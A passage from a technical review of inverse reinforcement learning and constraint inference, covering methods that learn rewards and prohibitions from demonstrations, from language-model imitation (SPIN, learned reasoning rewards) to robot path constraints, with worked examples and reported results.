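log(1 + e^(−*t*)), where *t* = λ log[p_new(*y*) / p_old(*y*)] − λ log[p_new(*y*′) / p_old(*y*′)]

The constant λ controls how far the new model moves from the old one. The loss is small when training has raised the probability of the recorded answer much more than the probability of the model's own answer. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

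Chen and colleagues used 50,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Over four rounds, its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. More supervised fine-tuning on the full set of 200,000 examples added less than one point. The recorded answers came from an OpenAI model, so the experiment shows that the contrast helps a model imitate another model, but it is only indirect evidence that the contrast helps a model imitate people.

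*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) connects SPIN to IRL by describing its training as a contest in which a reward is trained to widen the gap between the demonstrator's average score and the model's, while the model is trained to close it. The gap is the same subtraction as in maximum-entropy IRL, with a learned score in place of fixed features.

However, SPIN's contrast is relative to the previous model. According to *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), recorded answers under SPIN earned higher rewards than the model's own answers but remained less probable. So a model can learn to favour the recorded answers more than it used to and still be more likely to write its own.

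### Learning a reward from example answers

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested IRL more directly, on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They showed that one IRL method amounts to ordinary fine-tuning plus an extra term that ties the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows. If the weight of this term is zero, the method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. One version takes little compute because it uses only the recorded answers, and it accounts for the alternatives by summing over all possible next tokens. This version gave small gains in accuracy and more varied answers.

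Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the learned reward correlated with quality. They mixed in a small share of the model's own text, scored the model's answers with the learned reward, and compared the ranking with that of standard measures. For summaries of online posts, the rank correlation with one such measure was 0.64, against −0.05 for a reward extracted from an ordinarily fine-tuned model. For translation, it was 0.43 against −0.05. For school mathematics, where only the final number counts, it was 0.17. They found that the model's own text was important for consistent correlations.

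More recent methods let the model reason before it answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derived the IRL gradient for this case, which is again the difference between an average over the expert's answers and an average over the model's. In their method, a critic is given one expert answer and one model answer and has to identify the expert's. The model earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly.

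The critic may also return a tie. This matters for untaken actions because an expert who writes one good answer has not rejected the other good ones. Without the tie option, the smallest model's accuracy on a set of difficult mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 38.6%.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge to estimate the probability that an answer came from the reference set. That probability is the model's only reward, and the judge keeps training as the model improves. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses experts' written reasoning as well as their answers. According to Bou and colleagues, it also uses deliberately corrupted reasoning as a contrast.

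The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The last column is for reinforcement learning with a program that checks each answer. The other two methods don't use such a program.

| Source and task | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward learned from demonstrations | Reward from an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues: combine four numbers to make 24 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
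| Cai and colleagues: difficult mathematics, largest model | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Fanconi and colleagues: school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Fanconi and colleagues: medical questions, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Bou and colleagues: multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Bou and colleagues: write arithmetic as code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Bou and colleagues: convert chemical notation to a formula | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

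The learned reward usually outperformed copying, sometimes by a very wide margin, but copying did better on the chemistry task and on one set of medical questions. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may matter less for the chemistry task.

Reasoning probably explains much of the gap elsewhere too. In the multiplication task, the fine-tuned model learned from answers alone, while the other model could practise working them out and keep the methods that succeeded. Cai and colleagues also saw their model learn to try combinations, check them and backtrack, which the fine-tuned model did not do. These results are good evidence that a learned reward can teach skills that copying does not, but much weaker evidence that the model has learned why experts avoid certain answers.

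A related method, from *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), stays closer to the original idea of matching features. It trains a model so that features of its own complete answers match those of the reference answers. On coding and translation, the method beat supervised fine-tuning and did as well as reinforcement learning with an answer checker.

### Unlike the demonstrations, but not forbidden

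All of these methods push a model away from answers that differ from the demonstrations. That is a weaker lesson than learning that some answers are forbidden. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN can converge only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the people who wrote the examples never used semicolons, a model that matched them perfectly would never use them either, even though nobody had a rule against them.

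An experiment by Bou and colleagues shows this clearly, although they designed it to test something else. They asked a model for a credible research abstract without naming a subject, and gave the judge only biomedical abstracts as references. The share of the model's abstracts that were biomedical rose towards 100%. The model had learned to avoid physics and economics, although no one had prohibited them.

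A learner can also pick up a difference that is irrelevant to quality. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricted the learned reward to eight features that a person can inspect, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. Despite the title, another AI model, GPT-5.1, wrote the demonstrations for the main experiment, with separate sets for adults and children. A simple classifier learned to separate the demonstrations from the answers of the model being trained, and its score became the reward.

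With regular updates to the classifier, a 3-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 85.8% of comparisons that were not ties, against 79.0% after supervised fine-tuning alone. When the researchers froze the classifier after its first fit, the figure was only 58.1%. The classifier had learned to treat longer answers as more like the demonstrations, and the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the demonstrations. Regular updates kept the average length near 648 tokens.

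The choice of alternatives is a deeper reason why these methods don't identify prohibitions. At the bridge, the learner compares what the traveller did with what a free traveller would have done, given the value of each route. SPIN compares a recorded answer with one the current model generates, but what the model tends to generate is a poor guide to what would have benefited the writer. The model may often produce clumsy phrases that no writer would want, and training against them doesn't help identify rules.

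The opposite case is more serious. Some forbidden answers may be tempting, yet so rare in the model's output that they never appear in its training samples. The demonstrations don't contain them either, so neither average leads the learner to penalise them directly. A later change in prompts or incentives could make such answers common, just as the roadworks made the shorter bridge attractive.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

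A failed demonstration is different evidence from an untaken action, because someone performed the action and someone judged the result bad. If a recording of a traveller on the shorter bridge is labelled "failure", the learner can use it without information about whether the bridge was worth using or whether other travellers had heard of it. The model's own answers in SPIN have no such label. They serve as the contrast only because the model wrote them, and some may be good.

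Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum-entropy IRL to use both kinds of demonstration. Their learner keeps two weights for each feature and adds them together to form the reward. It adjusts one in the usual way, to match the successful demonstrations. It sets the other to

(features expected under the model − features in the failed demonstrations) / λ

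so that a feature more common in the failures than in the model's behaviour gets a negative weight. The constant λ starts large, which makes the failures almost irrelevant at first, and shrinks as training goes on.

A failure label doesn't specify whether the whole trajectory was bad or only one detail of it. In one simulation, a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle, and in the failed runs it reached the target but hit the obstacle on the way. The learner still kept the target as a goal, because the successful runs also reached it and so counted as evidence in its favor. A cruder learner might have concluded from the failures that reaching the target was bad.

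Another simulation shows how little a learner may get from avoidance alone. The successful runs reached the target and kept clear of the obstacle. But with demonstrations from only five starting positions, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, so it did not mark the obstacle as something to avoid. When failed runs were added, the learned reward dropped at the obstacle and in the squares around it.

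Shiarlis and colleagues also recorded 47 drives in which an expert steered a real telepresence robot, a screen on wheels for remote visitors, towards one person while avoiding another. For safety, they produced the 59 failures in a simulator, by deliberately running into people, following them or stopping beside them. Nobody knew the true reward for polite driving, so they fitted one reward to the good drives and another to the bad ones, and tested the learners against both. The learner that used failures scored higher on the reward for good driving than the one that used only good drives. The two were about equal on the reward for bad driving, which suggests that copying the good drives was enough to avoid the bad behaviour.

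Even a clear failure does not always violate a prohibition. A traveller may fail by arriving late or falling in the river, and a robot may fail by dropping a cup. To learn a prohibition from failures, the learner needs labels that separate violations from accidents and poor performance.

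## People walking round an obstacle: finding the most likely prohibition

When no labels mark violations, the learner has to rely on the actions people don't take, as it did in the example of the two bridges. That example had only one possible prohibition. But people crossing a room stay off dozens of patches of floor, any of which might be out of bounds, and the learner has to work out which prohibition, or which combination, best explains their paths.

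Scobee and Sastry rank candidate prohibitions by how probable each would make the observed behaviour. The earlier method they build on could list places where the demonstrator would have earned more, but it had no principled way to rank them.

### From expected behaviour to the best prohibition

The method starts from a nominal model, an MDP that contains everything the learner knows except the missing rule. A generic nominal model is broad and simple, like the car model that allows 500 km/h, and its reward may be just "reach the goal quickly". A baseline model describes one place at a time when the learner knew it well. The learner can estimate the reward from how people behaved then, and any constraint it infers later is a change since that time. A baseline therefore provides evidence of what people want when the suspected rule does not apply, which the learner lacked in the bridge example.

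A set of prohibitions *C* removes some trajectories from the nominal model. The partition function Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over the trajectories that *C* permits.

As before, β is absorbed into the reward. If *N* independent demonstrations all respect *C*, their joint probability is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)^N

If any demonstration violates *C*, the probability is zero. Otherwise, the learner can raise the probability only by making Z(C) smaller, because the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed.

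Let *m* be the probability, under the nominal model, that a demonstrator takes a trajectory that *C* deletes. Then Z(C) is (1 − *m*) times its original value, and each demonstration becomes 1 / (1 − *m*) times as probable. The best set of prohibitions therefore removes the most expected behaviour without removing any observed behaviour. Similarly, in the bridge example, a single avoidance multiplied the odds by 1 / (1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of taking the shorter bridge.

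### Three routes across a room

Suppose a room has three routes with rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and everyone takes the middle one. The weights are e⁻² = 0.135, e⁻³ = 0.050 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018, which add to 0.203. Without a prohibition, the middle route has a probability of 0.050 / 0.203, or about 0.24.

| Forbidden routes | Expected behaviour removed | Probability of the middle route | Chance that ten people all take it |
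|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.24 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| The worst | 9% | 0.27 | 1 in 505,000 |
| The best | 67% | 0.73 | 1 in 23 |
| Both | 76% | 1 | certain |

Forbidding the best route explains far more of the data than forbidding the worst, because people would otherwise have used the best route most of the time. But forbidding both explains the data perfectly. In any model, if there is no limit on what the learner may forbid, the most likely set of prohibitions covers every state and action that the demonstrations don't contain, including stepping on any tile that the walkers happened to miss.

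Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to prevent this. The learner could choose from a library of plausible rules, such as regions that an engineer has calculated to be dangerous. It could be penalized for each prohibition it adds, but it would then have to compare every possible combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each new candidate. Scobee and Sastry's own solution is to consider only minimal prohibitions, each covering a single state, action or feature of the environment, and to add them one at a time until the next one explains too little.

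### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the nominal model and no added prohibitions.
2. Compute how a noisily rational demonstrator would behave in the current model. For each candidate prohibition, find the share of trajectories that would violate it at least once.
3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration violates, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
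4. If this candidate improves the fit by more than a chosen threshold, add it to the model and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The "at least once" condition in step 2 required a new calculation. The standard maximum-entropy algorithm counts the average number of visits to each state, so a walker who crosses the same tile three times adds three visits, even though prohibiting that tile would remove only one trajectory. Scobee and Sastry therefore track what share of trajectories has already touched each state, action or feature at each time step, and count only the new arrivals.

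A greedy algorithm takes the best single step each time and never revises it, so it can miss the best combination. For example, suppose unused routes A and B each have a probability of 20%, and C and D each have 15%. Tile X lies on A and B, tile Y on A and C, and tile Z on B and D. The algorithm forbids X first, because that removes 40%, while forbidding Y or Z would remove 35%. Its second choice adds only 15%, for a total of 55%, whereas forbidding Y and Z would have removed all 70%.

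Scobee and Sastry prove a limit on this loss by treating the task as a maximum coverage problem, in which one tries to cover as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. After *i* steps, the algorithm has removed at least

1 − ((i − 1) / i)^i

of what the best combination of *i* prohibitions could remove. This is 100% for one prohibition, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it never falls below about 63%. The guarantee concerns only how much expected behaviour the prohibitions remove. A learner could meet it with a set of prohibitions that are all false.

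### When to stop

A stopping rule based on the probability of the demonstrations would depend on how many there are. In the unrestricted room, one person takes the middle route with probability 0.24, but two people both take it with probability 0.06, although the second person behaved exactly like the first. Scobee and Sastry instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the observed one:

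KL = the sum, over observed trajectories, of P_observed(ξ) × log(P_observed(ξ) / P_model(ξ))

A KL divergence of zero means a perfect match. When everyone takes the middle route, the divergence starts at −log 0.24 = 1.41. It drops to 0.31 when the learner forbids the best route, and to zero when it also forbids the worst. The first prohibition lowers the divergence by 1.09 and the second by 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the learner would accept the first and reject the second. With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry chose for their experiments, it would accept both.

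The formulas above imply that a prohibition that removes a share *m* of the behaviour expected under the current model lowers the divergence by −log(1 − *m*). A threshold of 0.1 therefore accepts any prohibition that removes more than 9.5% of this behaviour and that no demonstration contradicts.

This condition does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The algorithm forbids the other two routes whether one walker or a thousand take the middle one. Extra demonstrations help only when they go to new places, which eliminates candidates. In the bridge calculation, by contrast, each avoidance made a prohibition more probable. Ignoring the number of demonstrations is a weakness when data are scarce, because someone who has avoided the worst route once has given almost no evidence of a rule against it.

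### A test on a grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The demonstrator starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right one, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Longer paths earn less reward. Some cells are green and others blue, and a prohibition can apply to a cell, a direction of movement or a colour. That makes 91 minimal prohibitions and more than 10²⁷ combinations, too many to check one by one.

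The algorithm found true prohibitions of all three kinds from 100 demonstrations, starting with a colour, then a direction, then cells. A rule against a colour can remove more expected behaviour than a rule against a single cell because it closes several cells at once. However, the algorithm missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lies to the right, so that move would be rare in the demonstrations even if it were permitted.

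Missing this rule does little harm on the same journey, for the same reason that the rule is hard to detect. But the omission could matter a great deal if a robot used the learned rules to travel from right to left.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten trials for each setting. They measured the false positive rate, the share of inferred prohibitions that were not real. The rate rose with lower thresholds, which let the algorithm accept rules that explained less, and fell with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the observed paths closely even though many of its prohibitions were false, so a close match is poor evidence that the inferred rules are correct.

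The simulated demonstrators also followed exactly the noise formula that the learner assumed, so this was an easy test. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on the same grid with a method that learns a penalty for each state, action and colour. They converted each penalty into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a prohibition, and counted those scoring at least 0.6 as prohibitions. Their method, designed mainly for soft constraints, performed better than Scobee and Sastry's when there were few demonstrations and about the same when there were more. The scores are not well-calibrated probabilities, because a penalty of zero gets a score of 0.27.

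### A test with 16 volunteers

In the second experiment, people walked from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal with an obstacle on the floor between them. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and converted each walk into a path through the squares. They used recordings of people walking through the same space without the obstacle to learn a distance-based reward for the baseline model. They then gave the algorithm the paths of 16 volunteers who had walked round the obstacle. The algorithm could infer prohibitions only on squares.

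The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it did not mark every square the obstacle covered. The squares it marked blocked the usual ways in, so few expected paths reached the others, and forbidding those too would have explained almost nothing more about where people walked. The algorithm also marked three squares that were not part of the obstacle. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but it could also have added more false squares.

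This result is more impressive than the grid test in one respect, because real walkers don't choose their paths according to exp(βR). But the experiment is small, with one start, one goal and one large object in the way. It also doesn't show that the method can distinguish a rule from a physical barrier, because people would have taken similar paths around a rug that nobody was allowed to step on.

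False prohibitions remain a problem in recent work that uses the same greedy search. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to groups of people who obey the same rules but want different things. Its algorithm repeatedly sorts the trajectories into groups, estimates what each group wants, and adds prohibitions that apply to everyone. It considers prohibiting only cells that no one visited.

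One test of the algorithm used a 6-by-6 grid and 20 trajectories, ten from a simulated walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks. The algorithm wasn't told which were which. Neither walker could enter the water. The algorithm found the water cells and roughly separated the two tastes. Different tastes help because the rock-lover may cross a cell that the grass-lover avoids, which shows that the cell is allowed. But the algorithm also marked as forbidden several ordinary cells that neither walker had any reason to visit. Demonstrations of several tasks can remove more of these errors by giving people reasons to go to more places.

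### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The exp(R) formula is exact only if the outcome of every action is certain. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their answer is still a good approximation when chance has little effect on behaviour, but it can be very inaccurate when chance matters.

Suppose a walker can take a safe path worth −3 or cut across ice. Half of those who cross the ice stay upright and get a reward of 0, and half fall and get −10. If the learner weights whole trajectories by exp(R) and by the probability of each outcome, the ice gets a weight of about 0.5 and the safe path gets 0.05. The model then predicts that a walker with no prohibition would choose the ice 91% of the time, because the formula gives extra weight to lucky crossings, as though walkers could choose not to fall. The ice is worth −5 on average, which is worse than the safe path, and a noisily rational walker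 would choose it about 12% of the time. Seeing one walker avoid the ice multiplies the odds that it is prohibited by 11 under the first model, but by only 1.1 under the second.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, correct this with maximum causal entropy, a version of the noise model in which each choice depends only on what the demonstrator knows at that moment. It works backwards from the end of the task:

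Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V over the possible next states

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all permitted actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and V is the value of being in *s* before choosing an action. Because Q uses an average, the model now gives the ice its value of −5.

A new prohibition lowers V at the starting state, and the most likely prohibition is the one that lowers it most without ruling out any demonstration. When actions have deterministic outcomes, this is the same as choosing the prohibition that removes the largest share of the expected behaviour. McPherson and colleagues compute the change for all candidates in a single backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the size of the model no faster than in the original method.

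Chance can also lead a person to break a rule by accident, as when someone walking beside a pond slips and falls in. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which forbid any action whose probability of leading to a particular state exceeds a limit ψ. If ψ = 0, the demonstrator may take no risk of reaching the state, and if ψ = 1, there is no restriction.

The learner can infer the limit as well as the state. A lower limit removes at least as much expected behaviour, so the learner picks the lowest limit that allows every demonstrated action and leaves at least one action available in each neighbouring state. If the riskiest step anyone took had a 5% chance of ending in the pond, the inferred limit is at least 5%, whether or not anybody fell in. One reckless walker among a hundred careful ones can therefore set the inferred limit for all of them.

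McPherson and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. The first five prohibitions the algorithm chose were correct. The first three made the demonstrations much more probable, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The sixth wrongly forbade something at the edge of the area the demonstrators had used, and the algorithm missed true prohibitions farther out. The researchers fixed ψ at 0.25 for every cell, so the experiment shows that the method can find forbidden places but not that it can measure how much risk people accept.

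### Continuous movement

Real walkers and robots move continuously, not from square to square. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) approximates continuous motion with a table of states and actions, closely enough for the same inference to work. The method recovered the constraints on simulated pendulums with two- and four-dimensional states from imperfect demonstrations that covered only a small part of the possible states.

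A table soon becomes too large as the number of dimensions grows, so Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network that estimates the probability that an action is permitted in a given state. According to Liu and colleagues, forbidding everything outside the demonstrations is a trivial solution here, as it was in the three-route example, so training includes a term that discourages the network from forbidding too much.

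In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) also train a network, but they use only safe demonstrations and don't need to know in advance how the robot moves. The learner first estimates how the robot moves from the demonstrations. It then looks for places where a small change to the demonstrated path would have increased the reward, since something must have stopped the demonstrator from making that change. It also generates nearby trajectories with higher rewards than the demonstrations and treats them as examples of violations, so no robot has to perform them.

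In simulated control tasks, this method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that also learn from fixed recordings. The main earlier method needed additional recordings that might contain violations. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrators did nearly as well as the rules allowed. If a demonstrator was merely clumsy, the generated improvements would be legal, but the network would learn to forbid them.

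### A probability for each prohibition

The greedy algorithm returns a single set of prohibitions without showing which ones barely passed the threshold. Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate a posterior distribution, which does show this.

With three routes, one can do this by hand. The learner need not consider a prohibition on the middle route, because everyone uses it, which leaves the four possibilities in the rows of the earlier table. The next table gives the posterior probability that each untaken route is forbidden, under two priors that treat the routes as independent.

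| People who took the middle route | Best route, 50% prior | Worst route, 50% prior | Best route, 5% prior | Worst route, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 57% | 14% | 6% |
| 3 | 98% | 72% | 60% | 10% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% | 55% |

With a 5% prior, both routes are probably still open after one walker, and only the best route is seriously suspect after three. The greedy algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 would have forbidden both routes after the first walker. But even with the 5% prior, the worst route is probably forbidden after ten walkers, because the noise model has the same weakness here as it had with the disliked bridge.

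A larger map has too many sets to list, since even 81 cells give more than 10²⁴. Liu and colleagues explain that the Bayesian method draws samples instead. Each sample marks every state as permitted or forbidden and sets a penalty for violations. The learner computes how probable the demonstrations would be under each sample, using the causal-entropy model to handle chance outcomes. It draws the samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to another and visits the more probable ones more often.

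The samples can be summarised by reporting the single most probable set or by averaging them, which gives each state its own probability of being forbidden. The two summaries can lead to different decisions. After ten walkers and with a 5% prior, the most probable set forbids both routes, so a robot that used only this set would treat the worst route as closed, even though the average gives only a 55% chance that it is forbidden.

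According to Liu and colleagues, the method starts from an uninformative prior. If that prior is uniform, the most probable set of prohibitions after a single walker already includes both routes the walker didn't take, just as one avoidance was enough at the bridge.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method learns more accurate constraints and produces safer behaviour than earlier methods. It can also learn from fragments of trajectories, or even from unconnected pairs of states and actions, so a camera that covers only part of a room would still provide usable evidence. But the sampling becomes impractical when states are continuous. Liu and colleagues describe a later approach in which a neural network estimates a distribution for how permissible each action is. Another approach returns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one, with a confidence level set by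 the user. It can also indicate when the learner has seen enough demonstrations.

A posterior is also useful for deciding what to observe next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm for continuous spaces that uses a Gaussian process for this, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm fits the model to the existing demonstrations, draws several possible versions of the unknown constraint from it, and uses them to work out which new demonstrations would be most informative.

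In the three-route room, watching an eleventh person make the same trip would be a slow way to find out whether the worst route is prohibited. It would be better to ask someone to start from a place where that route is the quickest way to the goal. Taking the route would rule out a prohibition, while going the long way round would make the case for one much stronger.

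## Cheaper robot paths: what can be proved to be forbidden

Under a noisily rational model, a detour can make a prohibition very probable but never certain. Robotics researchers often make a stronger assumption, that the demonstrator takes the optimal path the rules allow. A single detour can then prove that a prohibition exists.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this idea to infer where a robot must not go. The learner is given the cost of each path (cost is reward with the sign reversed), how the robot can move, and where each trip starts and ends. It generates paths the robot could have followed at a lower cost than the demonstrated one. Since the demonstrator took none of them, each must break an unknown rule somewhere along the way, although the location can't be determined yet.

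### Narrowing down the forbidden cells

To locate the violation, the learner divides the space into cells. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Every path then gives one condition:

- for a demonstrated path, the sum of O(z) over its cells = 0
- for a cheaper path, the sum of O(z) over its cells ≥ 1

The learner solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, to find zeros and ones that meet all the conditions. Usually many solutions exist, so a cell that is 1 in one solution may be 0 in another. To test a cell, the learner fixes it at 0 and solves the program again. If there is no solution, the cell is forbidden under every explanation that fits the data.

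Suppose a robot moves up, down, left or right on this grid, and each move costs 1.

| T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | B | G |
| U1 | U2 | U3 | U4 |

The demonstrator takes the robot from S to G along the top row, which costs 5. The only cheaper path costs 3 and runs straight through A and B, so the rule must forbid A, B or both, which gives O(A) + O(B) ≥ 1. If the learner sets O(A) to 0, a solution with O(B) = 1 remains, and vice versa, so it has not proved that either cell is forbidden.

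In a second demonstration, the robot goes from U2 straight up to T2. This path passes through A, so O(A) = 0. The only remaining possibility is O(B) = 1, which proves that B is forbidden.

The 12 cells allow 4,096 possible rules. The first demonstration leaves 64 of them, the cheaper path cuts these to 48, and the second demonstration cuts them to 8. The remaining rules all forbid B and differ only in which of U1, U3 and U4 they forbid, since no path has touched those cells. The learner leaves them undecided, whereas a learner that only maximised likelihood would forbid them.

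Chou and colleagues ran a similar test on a 5-by-5 grid with diagonal moves and a U-shaped forbidden region. They counted how many of the 33.6 million possible rules were not ruled out.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that fit the demonstrated paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Rules that also fit the cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three rules differ in which of two cells they forbid, and at least one of those cells must be forbidden. No trip on this grid has a cheaper path that passes through only one of the two, so the learner can't separate them as it separated A from B.

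On such a small grid, the learner can list every cheaper path. In larger spaces, Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling. It starts from the demonstrated path and repeatedly deforms it in a random direction, by a random amount that keeps it feasible and cheaper than the demonstration. They often deform only a short segment, because a long detour gives little information. A cheaper path with one undecided cell eliminates half of the rules, while a path with ten eliminates only the rules that allow all ten, which is one rule in 1,024 if nothing else is known about those cells.

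### Why the interior stays unproved

The learner can't prove that the middle of a large forbidden region is forbidden, however many demonstrations it gets. Chou and colleagues prove that if a robot moves at most a distance Δx per time step, every state the learner can prove forbidden lies within Δx of the region's edge.

A cheaper path shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. The learner can prove that a particular state is forbidden only if all the others on the path are established as allowed, including the ones just before and just after it. Any state proved forbidden this way is therefore one step from an allowed state. A path that goes deeper into a forbidden region crosses other forbidden states on its way in and out, and any of those could be the reason the demonstrator avoided it.

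For example, suppose the forbidden cells form a solid five-by-five square and the robot can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The theorem shows that the learner can't prove the inner nine cells are forbidden, which leaves the outer ring of 16. If paths are ranked by length, only the four corners can be proved forbidden. Cutting across a corner cell shortens a trip round the square, so one demonstration can prove that the corner is forbidden. But entering any other cell in the ring and coming back out is always longer than going past it, so the demonstrator would avoid that cell with or without a rule.

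When movement is continuous, the step size shrinks to zero and the shell shrinks to the boundary. A learner that divides continuous paths into cells can mark some of the interior as forbidden, but it may also mark permitted cells close to the region.

Not knowing whether the interior is forbidden is harmless if the robot can't get there without crossing the shell. It could matter if the robot's stride is long enough to step over the shell, or if the learner has proved only part of the shell to be forbidden.

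*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) explains that knowing the region's shape can fill in the rest. If the learner knows that the region is a rectangle aligned with the grid, proving that two opposite corners of the 25-cell square are forbidden proves that the other 23 cells are too. But a wrong assumption about shape can produce false prohibitions. If the region is really L-shaped, a learner that assumes a rectangle may forbid the empty corner of the L. It can detect the mistake only if a demonstrator enters that corner, because no rectangle will then fit the data.

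The 2019 paper also compares this approach with learning a penalty by IRL. In one grid test, the learned penalty fit the single demonstration perfectly, but from a new starting point the best route under that penalty went through forbidden cells. The paper's own method proved which cells to avoid from the same demonstration, and its planned route stayed out of them.

### Demonstrators who waste effort

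These proofs fail if the demonstrator simply missed a cheaper path. If the learner knows that a demonstration costs at most (1 + δ) times the best possible cost, it can still be certain about any path that costs less than

(cost of the demonstration) / (1 + δ)

In the 12-cell grid, the demonstration cost 5 and the cheaper path cost 3, so the conclusion about A and B holds as long as the demonstrator's cost exceeds the best possible cost by less than two-thirds. The second demonstration shows that A is allowed even if the trip was inefficient, provided that the demonstrator obeys the rules.

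If δ is large, few paths have low enough costs to prove anything. Chou and colleagues therefore also tried a probabilistic version, using recordings of people who steered a simulated car round a box and between trees. The learner treated any path with a cost below 90% of the human's as certain to break a rule. From 90% to 100%, the assumed probability fell steadily from 1 to 0, so a path at 95% was given an even chance of being illegal. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, and this version does not guarantee that the cells it marks are forbidden.

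### When a constraint presses on the path

Generating cheaper paths is difficult for a robot with complicated dynamics, such as a drone. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids this step by examining the demonstrated path itself. The method also assumes less about the demonstrator, whose path only has to be locally optimal, meaning that no small, permitted change would improve it. This assumption suits people better, since a driver may take every bend efficiently without knowing of a shortcut across town.

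A path that is locally optimal satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Leaving out the constraints that the learner already knows, the main condition is

∇c(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ) = 0

Here c is the cost of path ξ, and g is a function that is positive where the path is forbidden and zero or negative where it is allowed. The symbol ∇ means the gradient with respect to the path. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the constraint affects the path. It can't be negative, and it must be zero wherever the path doesn't touch the constraint's boundary.

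If ∇c isn't zero, a small change to the path would lower its cost. The demonstrator didn't make that change, so a constraint must have ruled it out. If the known constraints don't rule it out, an unknown one must be active at that point on the path.

Suppose a robot goes from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) with one stop halfway, at height y. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of its two steps, which is 2 + 2y². The demonstrator stops at y = 0.5, where the cost rises with y at a rate of 4y = 2, so a slightly lower stop would have had a lower cost. If the learner knows that the rule has the form "stay at or above height θ", then g = θ − y and its gradient is −1. The condition becomes 2 − λ = 0, so λ = 2. Because λ isn't zero, the path must touch the boundary, so θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot had gone straight across at y = 0, λ would have been zero and the learner would know only that θ is at most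 0.

This result depends on knowing the form of the rule. Without that knowledge, a thin barrier at height 0.5 would explain the stop equally well, and the space below it might be open. A demonstrator who had compared all possible paths would have revealed more. The rule would then have to forbid every height between −0.5 and 0.5, because each one gives a cheaper path that differs in only one point.

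Chou and colleagues prove that a learner that assumes demonstrations are only locally optimal can never prove more states forbidden than one that assumes they are globally optimal and has examined every cheaper path. In practice, a learner can't examine every cheaper path when the dynamics are complicated, and in a quadcopter test the KKT method, which assumes only local optimality, learned more than sampling cheaper paths did.

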